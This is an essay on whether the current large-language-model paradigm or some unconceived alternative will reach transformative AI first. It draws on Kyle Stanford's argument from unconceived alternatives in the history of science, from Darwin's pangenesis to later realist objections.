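# Unconceived alternatives and the question of which AI paradigm reaches transformative capability

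## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have changed their basic methods several times since the 1950s, and they disagree about whether they must do so again before AI systems can transform the world economy. Some expect the present approach, built on large language models, to be enough. Others favor a rival approach that they can already describe. The approach that succeeds first could also be one that nobody has thought of yet. This possibility has a counterpart in the philosophy of science, where Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of the theories that later replaced their own.

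Forecasters usually ask a yes-or-no question about the present approach. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ask whether existing designs need only more computing power and data or whether AI needs fundamentally new ones. They call this arguably the central disagreement in the field. If existing designs are not enough, it is still an open question what would replace them and whether anyone has described it.

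### Transformative capability

The term "transformative AI" dates from 2016, when the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which a technology passes by meeting any one of these descriptions:

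- AI systems that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of its wages, at roughly what people cost.
- A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

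Transformative capability is AI ability sufficient to change the world about as much as those revolutions did, whether or not the change has happened yet. The wait between ability and change can be long. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment and from its measurable effect on society, and they cite research on American manufacturing, where the productivity gains from electricity trailed its first adoption by two to four decades. (They doubt that the same gap will hold for AI, since software spreads much faster than electric motors did.)

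The threshold for transformative AI is vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would amount to, and Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. This vagueness affects which approach would count as arriving first, because a lower threshold would be reached sooner and would therefore be more likely to be reached by the approach already in the lead.

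Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a different threshold from transformative AI, and usually a more demanding one. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, uses it for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Both definitions require broad ability, but a system could be transformative in Karnofsky's sense by speeding up a few important sciences while remaining poor at much that people find easy.

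The difference between AGI and transformative capability now matters in practice. Genewein and colleagues credit today's systems with proving that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an external force, can blow up in finite time. They also credit them with translating a 500,000-line program between programming languages in under two weeks, and with finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafting the patches. But they report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe, without additions, falls short of AGI. An expert can accept all of this, believe that language models will never be generally intelligent, and still expect them to reach transformative capability first, so surveys and quotations about AGI bear on the question only indirectly.

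### Paradigms and the current one

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" broadly to mean the theories, values, instruments and techniques that a scientific community shares. He also used it more narrowly to mean the model achievements, such as Newton's *Principia*, on which the community's members pattern their research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that scientists normally solve puzzles within a paradigm, and that a revolution occurs when they lose confidence in it and a rival replaces it.

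AI researchers use the word more loosely, for a family of systems that share a basic design and a way of learning. Such families overlap and borrow from one another. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, a white paper from the Computing Community Consortium, observe that many of the techniques that now make neural networks more efficient came out of earlier paradigms. Where one family ends and the next begins is itself a matter of dispute. With rough dates, these approaches have led the field:

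- Symbolic programs, from 1956: hand-written rules for manipulating symbols, such as statements in logic.
- Expert systems, in the 1980s: programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists.
- Statistical learning, in the 1990s and 2000s: methods that fit a model to data, often using features that people had picked out.
- Deep learning, from about 2012: neural networks with many layers, which learn the features as well.
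- Transformers, from 2017: the neural network design behind today's language models.

Jensen and colleagues treat the last two as a single paradigm.

In the current paradigm, developers pretrain large neural networks to predict text and other data, train them further with feedback and reinforcement learning, and run them as reasoning models and agents. The network is normally a transformer, which takes in a passage as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for each token, how much weight to give the others.

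In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes an enormous body of mostly human-made data and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average loss. The network learns grammar and facts because they help it predict the next token, without anyone programming them in.

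A network trained this way continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Developers therefore train it on examples of instructions carried out well, and then on feedback. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose results a program can check, such as an equation with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later stages, many of them built from artificial tasks, have started to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use.

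Developers then usually freeze the parameters, and any further gains come at run time. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and may try several approaches and choose among them, so the same network gives better answers with more computing time. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. The model sends a command to a tool such as a code interpreter, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step based on that result.

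### Proposed successors

Several researchers think that this recipe needs replacing, or at least a large addition. The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 were these:

- Learned world models. Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs is developing systems that learn an abstract picture of their surroundings from cameras and other sensors, and plan with it, without trying to predict every detail.
- Learning from experience by reinforcement. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions and much less from human text.
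- Continual learning. Sutton also argues for systems that never stop learning, and NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes one that adjusts to surprises while it plans.
- Brain-like learning algorithms. Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project builds on a theory of the cortex, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a system that learns as the brain does to overtake language models.
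- Program synthesis. François Chollet's company Ndea is working on systems that meet a new problem by searching for a short program that fits the examples, with neural networks to guide the search.

Not all of these are obviously successors. Genewein and colleagues separate evolutions of the current paradigm, which a large community already pursues with frontier-scale models, from true paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures or optimisation methods. They class continual learning as an evolution. World models fall into both categories. They give explicit world models as an example of a possible shift, but include robust internal ones among the next steps for current systems. So if a language model with a learned world model attached reached transformative capability, both LeCun's supporters and his critics could cite the result as support for their view.

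Other informed people have drawn up different lists. After roundtables with AI researchers in early 2025, Jensen and colleagues chose six candidates: neuro-symbolic AI (neural networks joined to logic), neuromorphic AI (hardware that imitates neurons), embodied AI, multi-agent AI, human-centred AI and quantum AI. The first two are closely related to program synthesis and brain-like learning, and embodied AI shares with world models the aim of learning from the physical world. Jensen and colleagues mention continual learning only as something that current models lack. Multi-agent AI has largely become a way of running the current paradigm. For example, Genewein and colleagues list among the achievements of current systems a tournament in which groups of agents pit hypotheses against each other to find new uses for existing drugs.

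Jensen and colleagues don't present their list of six as complete. They consider an eventual paradigm shift virtually inevitable and allow that it may lead to something "currently unforeseen". Their claim has no deadline, so the shift could come after the current paradigm has already reached transformative capability, and AI systems of the current kind might even find the new design.

### Pursued, dismissed, unconceived

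The approach that eventually wins is in one of three positions at any earlier date. It may be *already pursued*, meaning that people are seriously working on it and a fair number of experts give it a chance. The petrol car was in this position in 1900. American manufacturers built more steam cars and more electric cars than petrol cars that year, but petrol cars were on the road, and anyone listing the contenders would have included them.

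An alternative may be *dismissed*, meaning that somebody has formulated it but most experts judge it unpromising. For example, Katalin Karikó spent much of the 1990s failing to win grants for research on messenger RNA as a medicine, and in 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted her. In December 2020, American regulators authorised their first Covid-19 vaccines, which used messenger RNA.

An alternative may also be *unconceived*, meaning that it is a serious rival nobody has formulated at the time. In 2000, biologists who wanted to edit genes were engineering proteins called zinc-finger nucleases, which they had to redesign for each new target. The method that overtook this one after 2012 uses a bacterial enzyme, Cas9, that follows an easily changed RNA guide to the right place in the genome. Nobody could have listed it as an alternative in 2000, because nobody yet knew that bacteria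 had the defence system it comes from.

The positions are relative to a date (by 2013 many laboratories were using Cas9), and the line between conceived and unconceived approaches is blurry. Wishing for a capability doesn't count as formulating an approach. Jensen and colleagues distinguish between ends and means. People often name a capability they would like future AI to have, but much more rarely name a research approach that might credibly produce it. "A machine that learns like a child" is an end, and a great many designs that nobody has thought of would satisfy it. The brain-like algorithms that Byrnes expects are a hard case because the direction has a name and a literature, but nobody has worked out the algorithms in enough detail to build them.

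A forecaster needs different evidence for each position. If an approach is already being pursued, there is some evidence to examine, even when the approach is new. Genewein and colleagues point out that continued scaling is the only one of their routes beyond AGI for which one can fit a model to past data, but a young rival can still attract investment. Fortune (2025) reported that AMI Labs was in talks at a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it had launched, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, put its first funding round at a reported $1 billion. Investors can be wrong, but their bets are at least evidence that people with money at stake have examined the approach.

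A dismissed approach has a name and a set of arguments against it. The forecaster needs to know how good those arguments are and how often experts in the field have been wrong when they dismissed an approach, as many once did with neural networks. The forecaster's likely error is to give the approach too low a probability, which can be corrected by looking at it again.

An unconceived approach has no prototype and no critics, and nobody can weigh its merits against those of the current paradigm. It is also easy to leave out of a forecast. Someone who gives the current paradigm a 70% chance of reaching transformative capability first, and divides the other 30% among the five successors listed above, has given all unconceived approaches a combined chance of zero, probably without meaning to. Genewein and colleagues call true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict and add, sensibly, that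 this is no reason to ignore them. Their probability has to be estimated from indirect evidence, and the most obvious evidence is how often, in past transitions from one approach to another, the eventual winner had been on nobody's list.

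## Stanford's argument from the history of science

Kyle Stanford has collected evidence of this kind for scientific theories. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he uses it to argue that scientists today, like their predecessors, have probably overlooked serious rivals to the theories they accept. He is arguing against scientific realism, the view that the central claims of our best theories, including those about things nobody can observe directly, are at least probably or approximately true.

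### Inference by elimination

Scientists often reason by elimination. They list the possible explanations for a set of facts, find evidence against all but one, and accept the one that remains. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth must be the killer. The reasoning is good as long as the killer is one of the five.

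A small calculation shows how much that condition matters. Suppose the detective starts out 80% sure that one of the five suspects did it, with 16% on each, and leaves 20% for an outsider. Evidence then clears four suspects and has no bearing on the fifth or on outsiders. That leaves the fifth suspect's 16% and the outsider's 20%, so the probability that the fifth suspect did it is now 16/36, or about 44%. A detective who had never thought of an outsider would conclude from the same evidence that the fifth suspect was certainly guilty.

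Stanford accepts that people often meet the condition in everyday cases. He doubts that they meet it for what he calls fundamental theories, such as those about the constitution of matter, the remote history of the Earth and the smallest workings of the body. Nobody has a complete list of the possible explanations for these subjects.

Stanford's encyclopedia article *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* finds this worry in the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who noted that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes both account tolerably well for everything known. Mill added that there were "probably a thousand more" that our minds are "unfitted to conceive", because nothing in our experience resembles them.

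Pierre Duhem, a French physicist of the early twentieth century, made the same point about a famous experiment on light. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the theory that light is a wave in a medium implied the opposite. Léon Foucault's apparatus showed that light travels faster in air. Duhem asked whether this result would prove the wave theory, even if it disposed of the particle theory for good. In geometry, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true. But light might be neither of the things that physicists had proposed, and no experiment comparing those two could exclude a third that nobody had described. (Physicists now use a quantum theory of light that fits neither description.)

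Later philosophers tried to show that every theory has a rival that fits all *possible* evidence. Newton's physics, for example, makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Stanford finds such rivals unconvincing, since a Newtonian can decline to say how fast the universe is drifting. Other rivals come from general recipes, such as claiming that a theory holds only while somebody is looking, but these rely on a kind of doubt that would undermine any belief.

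Stanford therefore relies on a weaker idea, which the philosopher Larry Sklar called "transient" underdetermination, where today's evidence supports two theories about equally well but later evidence could decide between them. A single case is no great threat, since scientists can wait for more evidence. It becomes a serious threat if it is also recurrent, so that whenever scientists settle on a theory, there is probably a quite different one that the existing evidence supports just as well.

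Bas van Fraassen had come close to this in 1989 with an objection to inference to the best explanation. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, break that inference into steps: scientists develop a set of hypotheses, rank them by how well they explain the facts, and infer that the top one is probably true. Even if the ranking is correct, the conclusion can be false, because the top hypothesis may be the best of a bad lot. Van Fraassen appealed only to the possibility of a better theory outside the set, and many philosophers don't think a bare possibility justifies giving up a belief. Philip Kitcher, responding to worries of this sort, in effect asked to see the rival first and then consider whether it is serious. Stanford cannot produce the rivals to present theories, because nobody has conceived of them yet, so he tries to show from the historical record that they probably exist.

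### The New Induction

An induction is an inference from observed cases to others, and Stanford calls his argument the New Induction. In Magnus's reconstruction it runs roughly as follows:

1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of serious alternatives to their favourite theories, which were successful at the time.
2. So present scientists also fail to conceive of serious alternatives to their own favourite theories.
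3. So we should not believe our best present theories insofar as they rest on inference by elimination.

Stanford counts an alternative as serious if some actual scientific community later accepted it. This excludes hypotheses that only philosophers have proposed, such as evil demons. He also holds that the evidence of the time supported the alternative about as well as it supported the theory scientists then accepted, since otherwise overlooking the alternative would not have mattered.

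Stanford thinks it likely that very different theories will replace our present ones, and he recommends that we withhold belief in present theories but go on using them as tools for prediction and control. Some critics give his conclusion a stronger form. Park (2019), in *New objections to the problem of unconceived alternatives*, takes the argument to imply that present theories are false.

The name "New Induction" refers back to an older argument, the pessimistic induction, which the philosopher Larry Laudan made famous in 1981. Laudan's argument is that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so ours probably will too. The New Induction is about theorists rather than theories. It observes that past theorists failed to think of alternatives to their theories, and infers that today's theorists are failing in the same way.

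This means one would have to count scientists rather than theories. Magnus points out that a definite number of scientists worked between 1800 and 1850, even if historians would struggle to sample them fairly. There is probably no definite number of theories that people considered in those years, because nobody has a rule for where one theory stops and another begins. Stanford's conclusion is also narrower than that of the pessimistic induction, which casts doubt on every successful theory. His argument does not challenge theories that scientists have established by some method other than elimination.

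### Darwin, Galton and Weismann

Stanford took his main case from nineteenth-century biology because he expected unconceived alternatives to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. He also wanted to study scientists who shared the basic assumptions of present-day biologists.

In 1868 Charles Darwin published a theory of heredity called pangenesis. He supposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing, and collect in the reproductive cells. Those cells carry the gemmules to the offspring, where the gemmules direct its growth. The theory covered a wide range of facts. In Darwin's account, children resemble their parents because they grow from their parents' gemmules. An animal can regrow a lost limb because gemmules gather at the wound, and a trait can reappear after several generations because gemmules can lie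 dormant. Darwin also believed that parents pass on characteristics acquired during life, and circulating gemmules would explain that too.

In a theory like this, the parent's body produces the features of the child's body, as one photocopy produces the next. In modern genetics, by contrast, parent and child resemble each other because their bodies developed from shared hereditary material, like two prints from one negative. Stanford argues that a common-cause theory of this sort would have explained equally well the facts that mattered to Darwin, and that Darwin did not conceive of one.

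Stanford has two pieces of evidence that Darwin never thought of a common cause, rather than considering and rejecting it, which would make the episode an ordinary misjudgement. First, as Sample (2015) reports in *Stanford’s Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, Stanford finds in Darwin "no evidence of having considered and rejected the idea of a common cause". This is weak evidence by itself, since people do not write down everything they consider. Second, Darwin was perplexed when Francis Galton published a common-cause theory in 1875, in which a hereditary material called the stirp passes from parent to child without first spreading through the rest of the body. Someone who had already weighed and rejected the idea ought to have recognised it.

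Galton also overlooked alternatives, and *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) lists two that Stanford identifies. Galton assumed that units of hereditary material take effect automatically, and did not consider that one unit's effect might depend on its relations to others. He also assumed that the hereditary material itself develops into the organs of the body, and did not consider that it might encode them while remaining distinct from them.

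August Weismann, a German biologist of the next generation, wanted to know how a single fertilised egg gives rise to cells as different as blood and muscle. *Developmental Biology 12e Student Resources*, by Barresi and Gilbert, describes his answer, which was that the egg starts with a full set of "determinants" and the body's cells keep only some of them. Some cells keep the blood-forming determinants and others the muscle-forming ones, while only the future eggs and sperm keep them all. Weismann did not conceive of a process that would leave a complete set in every cell and still make the cells different. Biologists now know that a muscle cell and a nerve cell contain essentially the same genes but use different ones.

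Galton thought of what Darwin had missed, then overlooked possibilities that later biologists adopted. This sequence gives the case its force because noticing a predecessor's oversight did not make Galton good at noticing his own.

Stanford believes the pattern is general, and his most familiar further example is mechanics. Aristotle's physics gave way to Descartes's, Descartes's to Newton's, and Newton's to the mechanics of today. Stanford claims that at each stage the evidence for the reigning theory also gave compelling support to the later theories that replaced it, which nobody had yet imagined. This is a much bolder claim than the one about heredity. Galton published only seven years after Darwin, but more than two centuries separate Newton's *Principia* from Einstein's relativity, and a great deal else changed in between.

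### Could they have thought of it?

Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, argue that Stanford overlooks a distinction between theories scientists could have conceived at the time and theories they could not. They count a theory as conceivable at a given date if the necessary evidence, mathematics and methods exist, even if nobody has put them together, and as inconceivable if any of these are missing.

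Buonocore and colleagues' example of an inconceivable theory is special relativity in Newton's day. By 1905 Einstein could take for granted that many frames of reference, all moving uniformly relative to one another, serve equally well for stating the laws of motion, which James Thomson and Ludwig Lange had worked out in the 1880s. Einstein also knew Hippolyte Fizeau's measurements of the speed of light in moving water, and he had learned, above all from David Hume, that physicists should not rely on a concept such as simultaneity until they can say how it connects with experience. Newton had none of this. Buonocore and colleagues accept that Stanford's argument fits a short period around 1900, when physicists had the ingredients of relativity but had not yet combined them. For earlier periods, they argue, it reduces to the pessimistic induction, the familiar observation that theories get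 replaced.

They admit that the boundary is not absolute, since Aristarchus of Samos proposed in antiquity that the Earth orbits the Sun, against the physics of the day and without the data to support it. They also concede that one can tell only in hindsight which unconceived theories were conceivable.

Magnus raises a related difficulty about evidence. In 1785 every object that physicists had measured moved so slowly that relativistic effects were negligible. The measurements were therefore compatible with both relativity and Newton's theory, but that does not mean they supported the two equally. By the standards of 1785, relativity would have been an idle fantasy that physicists could reasonably set aside. Magnus compares it to the idea that we live in a computer simulation, which we would come to accept if we woke up outside the simulation tomorrow but are right to ignore today. So later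 acceptance of a theory does not prove that it was a serious rival earlier, though Stanford's test of seriousness assumes that it does.

According to Sample and Buonocore and colleagues, Stanford replies to such critics that appealing to historical context does not help the realist. If background assumptions kept earlier scientists from conceiving better theories, or would have led them to dismiss such theories, our own assumptions presumably do the same to us. Stanford adds that the heredity case avoids the problem because the scientists involved worked within a few decades of one another and shared a single context.

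This reply is fair up to a point. Knowing that a theory's successor is inconceivable, and not just unconceived, does little to help someone predict whether the theory will be overthrown. The distinction matters more to whether greater imagination would help. It might have led Darwin to Galton's theory, but Newton would still have lacked what Einstein had. Magnus's point about evidence is harder to answer. If relativity was not a serious option in 1785, Newtonians then may have been justified in believing their theory, even though it was false.

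### One scientist or a whole community

Darwin may not be a typical example. According to *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010), he first formulated pangenesis in the 1840s, using the physiology of that decade, and by 1868 it no longer agreed with newer research on cells. Privately, Darwin was still confident in the theory, and he wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that if it was stillborn it would one day reappear with another father.

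Novick and Scholl show that many of Darwin's colleagues were unpersuaded by pangenesis, including some who supported his theory of evolution. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it grouped the facts better than any earlier attempt, but objected that all its elements were inferences. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed as unknowns the existence of the gemmules, their two supposed affinities, and their power to multiply. Both men wanted independent evidence that gemmules exist and can do what Darwin's theory required. Novick and Scholl call this standard the *vera causa* (true cause) ideal and argue that it has guided biologists ever since. Geneticists after 1900 established that differences in the germ cells cause hereditary differences, then traced these to the chromosomes, and later showed by chemical analysis that nucleic acids carry them.

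If Novick and Scholl are right, biologists accept fewer theories by elimination than Stanford supposes, so his conclusion applies to fewer theories. Their history is a weaker objection to his first premise. Lewes and Delpino saw that Darwin had not proved his case, but this doesn't show that they had thought of a better theory.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber raised the general objection in 2008 that a single scientist can be very bad at thinking of alternatives while the community, given enough people and time, finds all of them. Ruhmkorff develops this objection. Stanford's detailed cases concern three men over about 25 years, in a scientific community far smaller than today's, and that community corrected each of their oversights fairly quickly.

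Stanford replies that no community could do this, because the space of possible theories appears to have vague boundaries and no limit. However long scientists search, they could not be confident of having covered it. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford (2006) therefore attributes the repeated failures to scientific communities as well as to individuals. But this reply turns the argument into a claim about how many good theories there are to find, which the biographies of Darwin, Galton and Weismann can't settle.

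### From past scientists to present ones

Ruhmkorff's own objection concerns this number. People may be bad at spotting tigers, but that does not mean a tiger is probably always nearby. Similarly, scientists may be bad at spotting alternatives in a field that has hardly any left.

Imagine a subject that allows only four serious theories, which scientists discover one at a time, each better than the last. A historian looking back from the fourth would find that every earlier theory had been replaced by one its first supporters had not conceived. The record would look just as Stanford describes it, but the fourth theory would have no unconceived rival. Ruhmkorff uses the name Scarcity for the hypothesis that fundamental fields allow relatively few plausible theories. If it is true, past failures are even encouraging, because each one rules out one of the few plausible theories.

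Stanford's sample is also a problem. His heredity cases are successive theories of the same phenomena, so at most one of them can be right judged by current science. Ruhmkorff argues that this reduces the effective sample to one. Historians cannot correct the bias by adding present theories to the sample, because Stanford cannot name their unconceived rivals, and realists cannot count them as cases without rivals when that is what is in dispute.

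None of this shows that Scarcity is true, and Ruhmkorff does not claim that it does. Anyone who accepts a theory by elimination must still give a reason to think the list of candidates was complete, and Ruhmkorff concedes that realists have not given one. Both sides therefore need evidence about particular fields.

Magnus tries to support Stanford without counting historical cases. People can hold only a handful of possibilities in mind, and scientists working within one of Kuhn's paradigms would make little progress if they waited until somebody had surveyed every alternative. These are good reasons to expect scientists to search narrowly, but they leave Ruhmkorff's question open, because a narrow search misses many alternatives only if many exist.

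Another way to resist the induction is to argue that science has improved. Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, considers Stanford's argument the most powerful challenge to realism but thinks realists can meet it. *How to be a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist* cites Devitt for the point that scientists now have instruments and other technologies that their predecessors lacked. Other realists add that we have more data and have eliminated more wrong hypotheses. Godfrey-Smith's observation about the size of modern science also supports this reply, which Finnur Dellsén has developed further.

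Magnus answers that better theories are not enough to block the New Induction. Peter Lipton had compared the growth of science to natural selection, in which the failure of unfit theories is a reason to expect fitter ones later. But scientists can choose only among theories that somebody has imagined, just as natural selection can work only on variants that have arisen. A realist must therefore show that *theorists* have improved enough at finding alternatives, since even a community ten times as good at this as Darwin's could miss the theory that matters.

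Stanford goes further in *Catastrophism, Uniformitarianism, and a Scientific Realism Debate That Makes a Difference* (2022), arguing that the deepest changes in how science works have made it more vulnerable to unconceived alternatives. Grant review might contribute to this, since a young researcher whose proposal will be judged by established scientists has good reason to propose work that they already consider sensible.

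Still, Devitt's point about instruments is stronger than Magnus allows. New instruments produce surprising results that prompt scientists to look for new theories, and they supply ingredients of the kind Buonocore and colleagues describe. A theory that has survived decades of such results, while thousands of people tried to improve on it, has passed a test that pangenesis never faced. How much that should reassure us depends on whether those people were looking for fundamental alternatives or refining the theory they had.

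### From missing rivals to disbelief

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, accepts nearly all of Stanford's argument up to this point, and finds it unsurprising that scientists fail to think of theories their successors will adopt. But Chakravartty calls the new argument a "novel red herring" because realists already needed an answer to the pessimistic induction, and the same answer works here.

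Selective realists respond that we should believe only those parts of a theory that are likely to survive its replacement. Over several decades, physicists from J. J. Thomson to Niels Bohr held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed in its negative charge, and experimenters could use that property to manipulate things systematically. Chakravartty holds that detailed causal knowledge of this kind is the best warrant for belief. An unconceived theory might overturn our picture of what an electron is without overturning our belief in its negative charge.

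Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, had already challenged defences of realism that give up large parts of our theories to save the rest, and his 2006 book continues the argument. We can easily say afterwards which parts of an old theory were responsible for its success, because we pick out the parts that we still believe. A realist needs a test that works in advance. Chakravartty's does, at least in principle, since one can ask today whether experimenters control a property. But it covers only some of what realists want to keep, because nobody manipulates the early universe or the common ancestors of living species.

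In *Second-level evidence for future-proof science?*, Alai (2024) asks whether we can identify securely true hypotheses in current science, given the pessimistic induction.

Magnus rejects the red-herring charge because selective realism is only one of several answers to the pessimistic induction, and some of the others do not carry over to Stanford's argument. Alexander Bird, for instance, points to many long-standing discoveries that nobody has refuted. That is a good reply to someone who argues from the falsity of past theories, but to answer Stanford, a realist would need a different set of examples, in which no scientist had thought of a new alternative.

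The other reason is that Stanford's argument explains why successful theories have often failed, which is an unexplained premise in the pessimistic induction. If scientists typically cannot survey all the serious alternatives, it makes sense that they would settle on workable theories that later proved false. Magnus thinks this helps to explain the mixed record of science, because the problem arises only where scientists depend on elimination and cannot tell whether their list of alternatives is complete.

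### What survives

Stanford sometimes presents his argument as a challenge to virtually all fundamental theories. *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) describes the argument as an induction from all domains and periods of past science to present and future science. Magnus argues that only a more modest version holds up, which applies to a theory if scientists reached it by elimination and have no good reason to think they considered every serious possibility.

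One has to check this theory by theory. Stanford lists the bending of distant starlight by gravity among the claims in doubt. But astronomers have observed the effect at the Sun during eclipses, and since the Sun is a typical star, they can extend the result to others by ordinary generalisation. Magnus also doubts that biologists depend on elimination when they conclude that humans and spiders share an ancestor. Gluons and dark energy are less clear, and there even a realist should be cautious. (The argument may also reach beyond theories, as Darrell Rowbottom maintains in extending it to other parts of scientific practice.)

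Stanford's cases do not give a rate that could replace this work. With such a rate, if 90% of past cases had gone Stanford's way, one might give the next case a 90% chance. Magnus doubts that this can work, because the reasons why scientists cannot complete their lists of alternatives differ so much between fields. Ruhmkorff adds that a proper count would need a rule for telling theories apart and some allowance for changes in the number of scientists and in how well they communicate. Stanford's cases do not come close to meeting these requirements.

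The historical cases do support the more limited claim that failure to think of a rival theory is weak evidence that none exists. Able scientists who had the relevant evidence have overlooked explanations that their successors found compelling. Failure to find a rival is stronger evidence in a field that allows few serious possibilities, or where many people have long looked hard for fundamental alternatives. Heredity in 1868 was not such a field. Few people were working on it, nobody had identified the hereditary material, and a better kind of theory appeared only seven years later.

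## Does the argument carry over from theories to AI designs?

Stanford's argument is about theories, and a transformer is not a theory. Rowbottom comes closest to extending the argument to technology in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, which argues that scientists fail to think of useful instruments, methods and experiments as well as theories, and that these failures matter because the available tools limit what evidence anyone can collect.

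The examples show that tools can arrive late for different reasons. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the density of the Earth with a torsion balance, which registers tiny forces by the twisting of a wire. Newton, whose theory of gravity the measurement drew on, had died seventy years earlier. Blind trials, in which subjects don't know which treatment they are getting, needed no new equipment. People could have run them for centuries, but the first recorded case dates from the late eighteenth century, when a royal commission in France investigated "animal magnetism". In 1960 the physicist Leonard Schiff proposed testing general relativity with a gyroscope in a satellite. The satellite was launched more than forty years later, and the final results appeared in 2011. Only the blind trial is clearly a tool that people could have had much earlier if they had thought of it.

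Rowbottom also points out that scientists can underrate a theory because nobody has yet found the best way of applying it. For over a century after Newton, physicists did not know how much his mechanics could predict, and some applications came only after Lagrange and Hamilton reformulated it. Similarly, reasoning models solve problems that the same network gets wrong when it answers immediately. So anyone who worries about unconceived approaches should also allow for unconceived ways of using the current paradigm, which make it more likely to be the one that reaches transformative capability.

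Rowbottom does not use the inference from past scientists to present ones, the step that Stanford's critics attacked most. The remaining challenge, to show that the list of candidates was complete, carries over easily to AI. A forecaster who expects the current paradigm to win because it beats every known rival needs a reason for ignoring the unknown ones.

Rowbottom's target is still belief in scientific theories, though, and tools come in only because they supply evidence. A contest between machines works differently.

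### Rival theories and rival machines

Two incompatible theories cannot both be true, but two different designs can both work, as propellers and jet engines both keep aircraft in the air. Learning that a better engine is possible therefore gives an engineer no reason to doubt that the present one runs.

Stanford's New Induction applies to conclusions that people reach by elimination. It therefore loses most of its force against the claim that the current paradigm *can* reach transformative capability. People who make that claim point to measured performance and its trends, and few argue that language models will succeed because everything else will fail. Elimination matters more for the claim that language models will get there *first*, since that claim compares them with every competitor, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

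An accepted theory can also be false before anybody has thought of a better one. Newton's mechanics was already false in 1785, when nobody had thought of relativity. But an unconceived AI design matters only if somebody invents it, builds it and gets it to transformative capability before any other design. Any of those steps can fail or take decades, as building Schiff's gyroscope did.

Whether one AI design is better than another can also depend on the chips, data and money available, whereas the truth of a theory such as relativity does not. A design that needs a thousand times more computing power than the world has is not a rival this decade but may be a strong one later. The question of whether a better design exists therefore has a definite answer only if it specifies a date.

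### Counting paradigms

To ask whether a new paradigm will win, we first have to decide what counts as new. Genewein and colleagues separate evolutions of the current paradigm from true shifts partly by how many people are working on them. Their description of the current paradigm includes transformers and frozen parameters. Yet the evolutions they discuss include continual learning, which could mean unfreezing the parameters, and designs such as Mamba, which handle long sequences without comparing every token with every other as a transformer does. By this standard, oddly, a system with both features could lack two defining parts of the paradigm and still belong to it. Their examples of possible shifts include analog computing, pretraining by reinforcement learning, and spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as nerve cells do.

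If an idea counts as an evolution partly because it is popular, then a shift is more or less by definition something few people are working on, so it is unsurprising that shifts are hard to predict. An idea can also go from being a shift to being an evolution without changing, because a few large laboratories take it up.

Where we draw the line between paradigms can decide who turns out to have been right. Suppose a reasoning model reaches transformative capability. It has the same kind of network and pretraining as earlier language models, so most people would credit the current paradigm. But it owes much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to extra computing time when it answers. Genewein and colleagues themselves say that scaling up pretraining alone will not produce AGI, and that standard practice has already moved beyond it. A critic who said in 2021 that predicting text would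 never be enough could therefore claim to have been right about the method people were then scaling up, and a supporter who said that large language models would get there could also claim to have been right.

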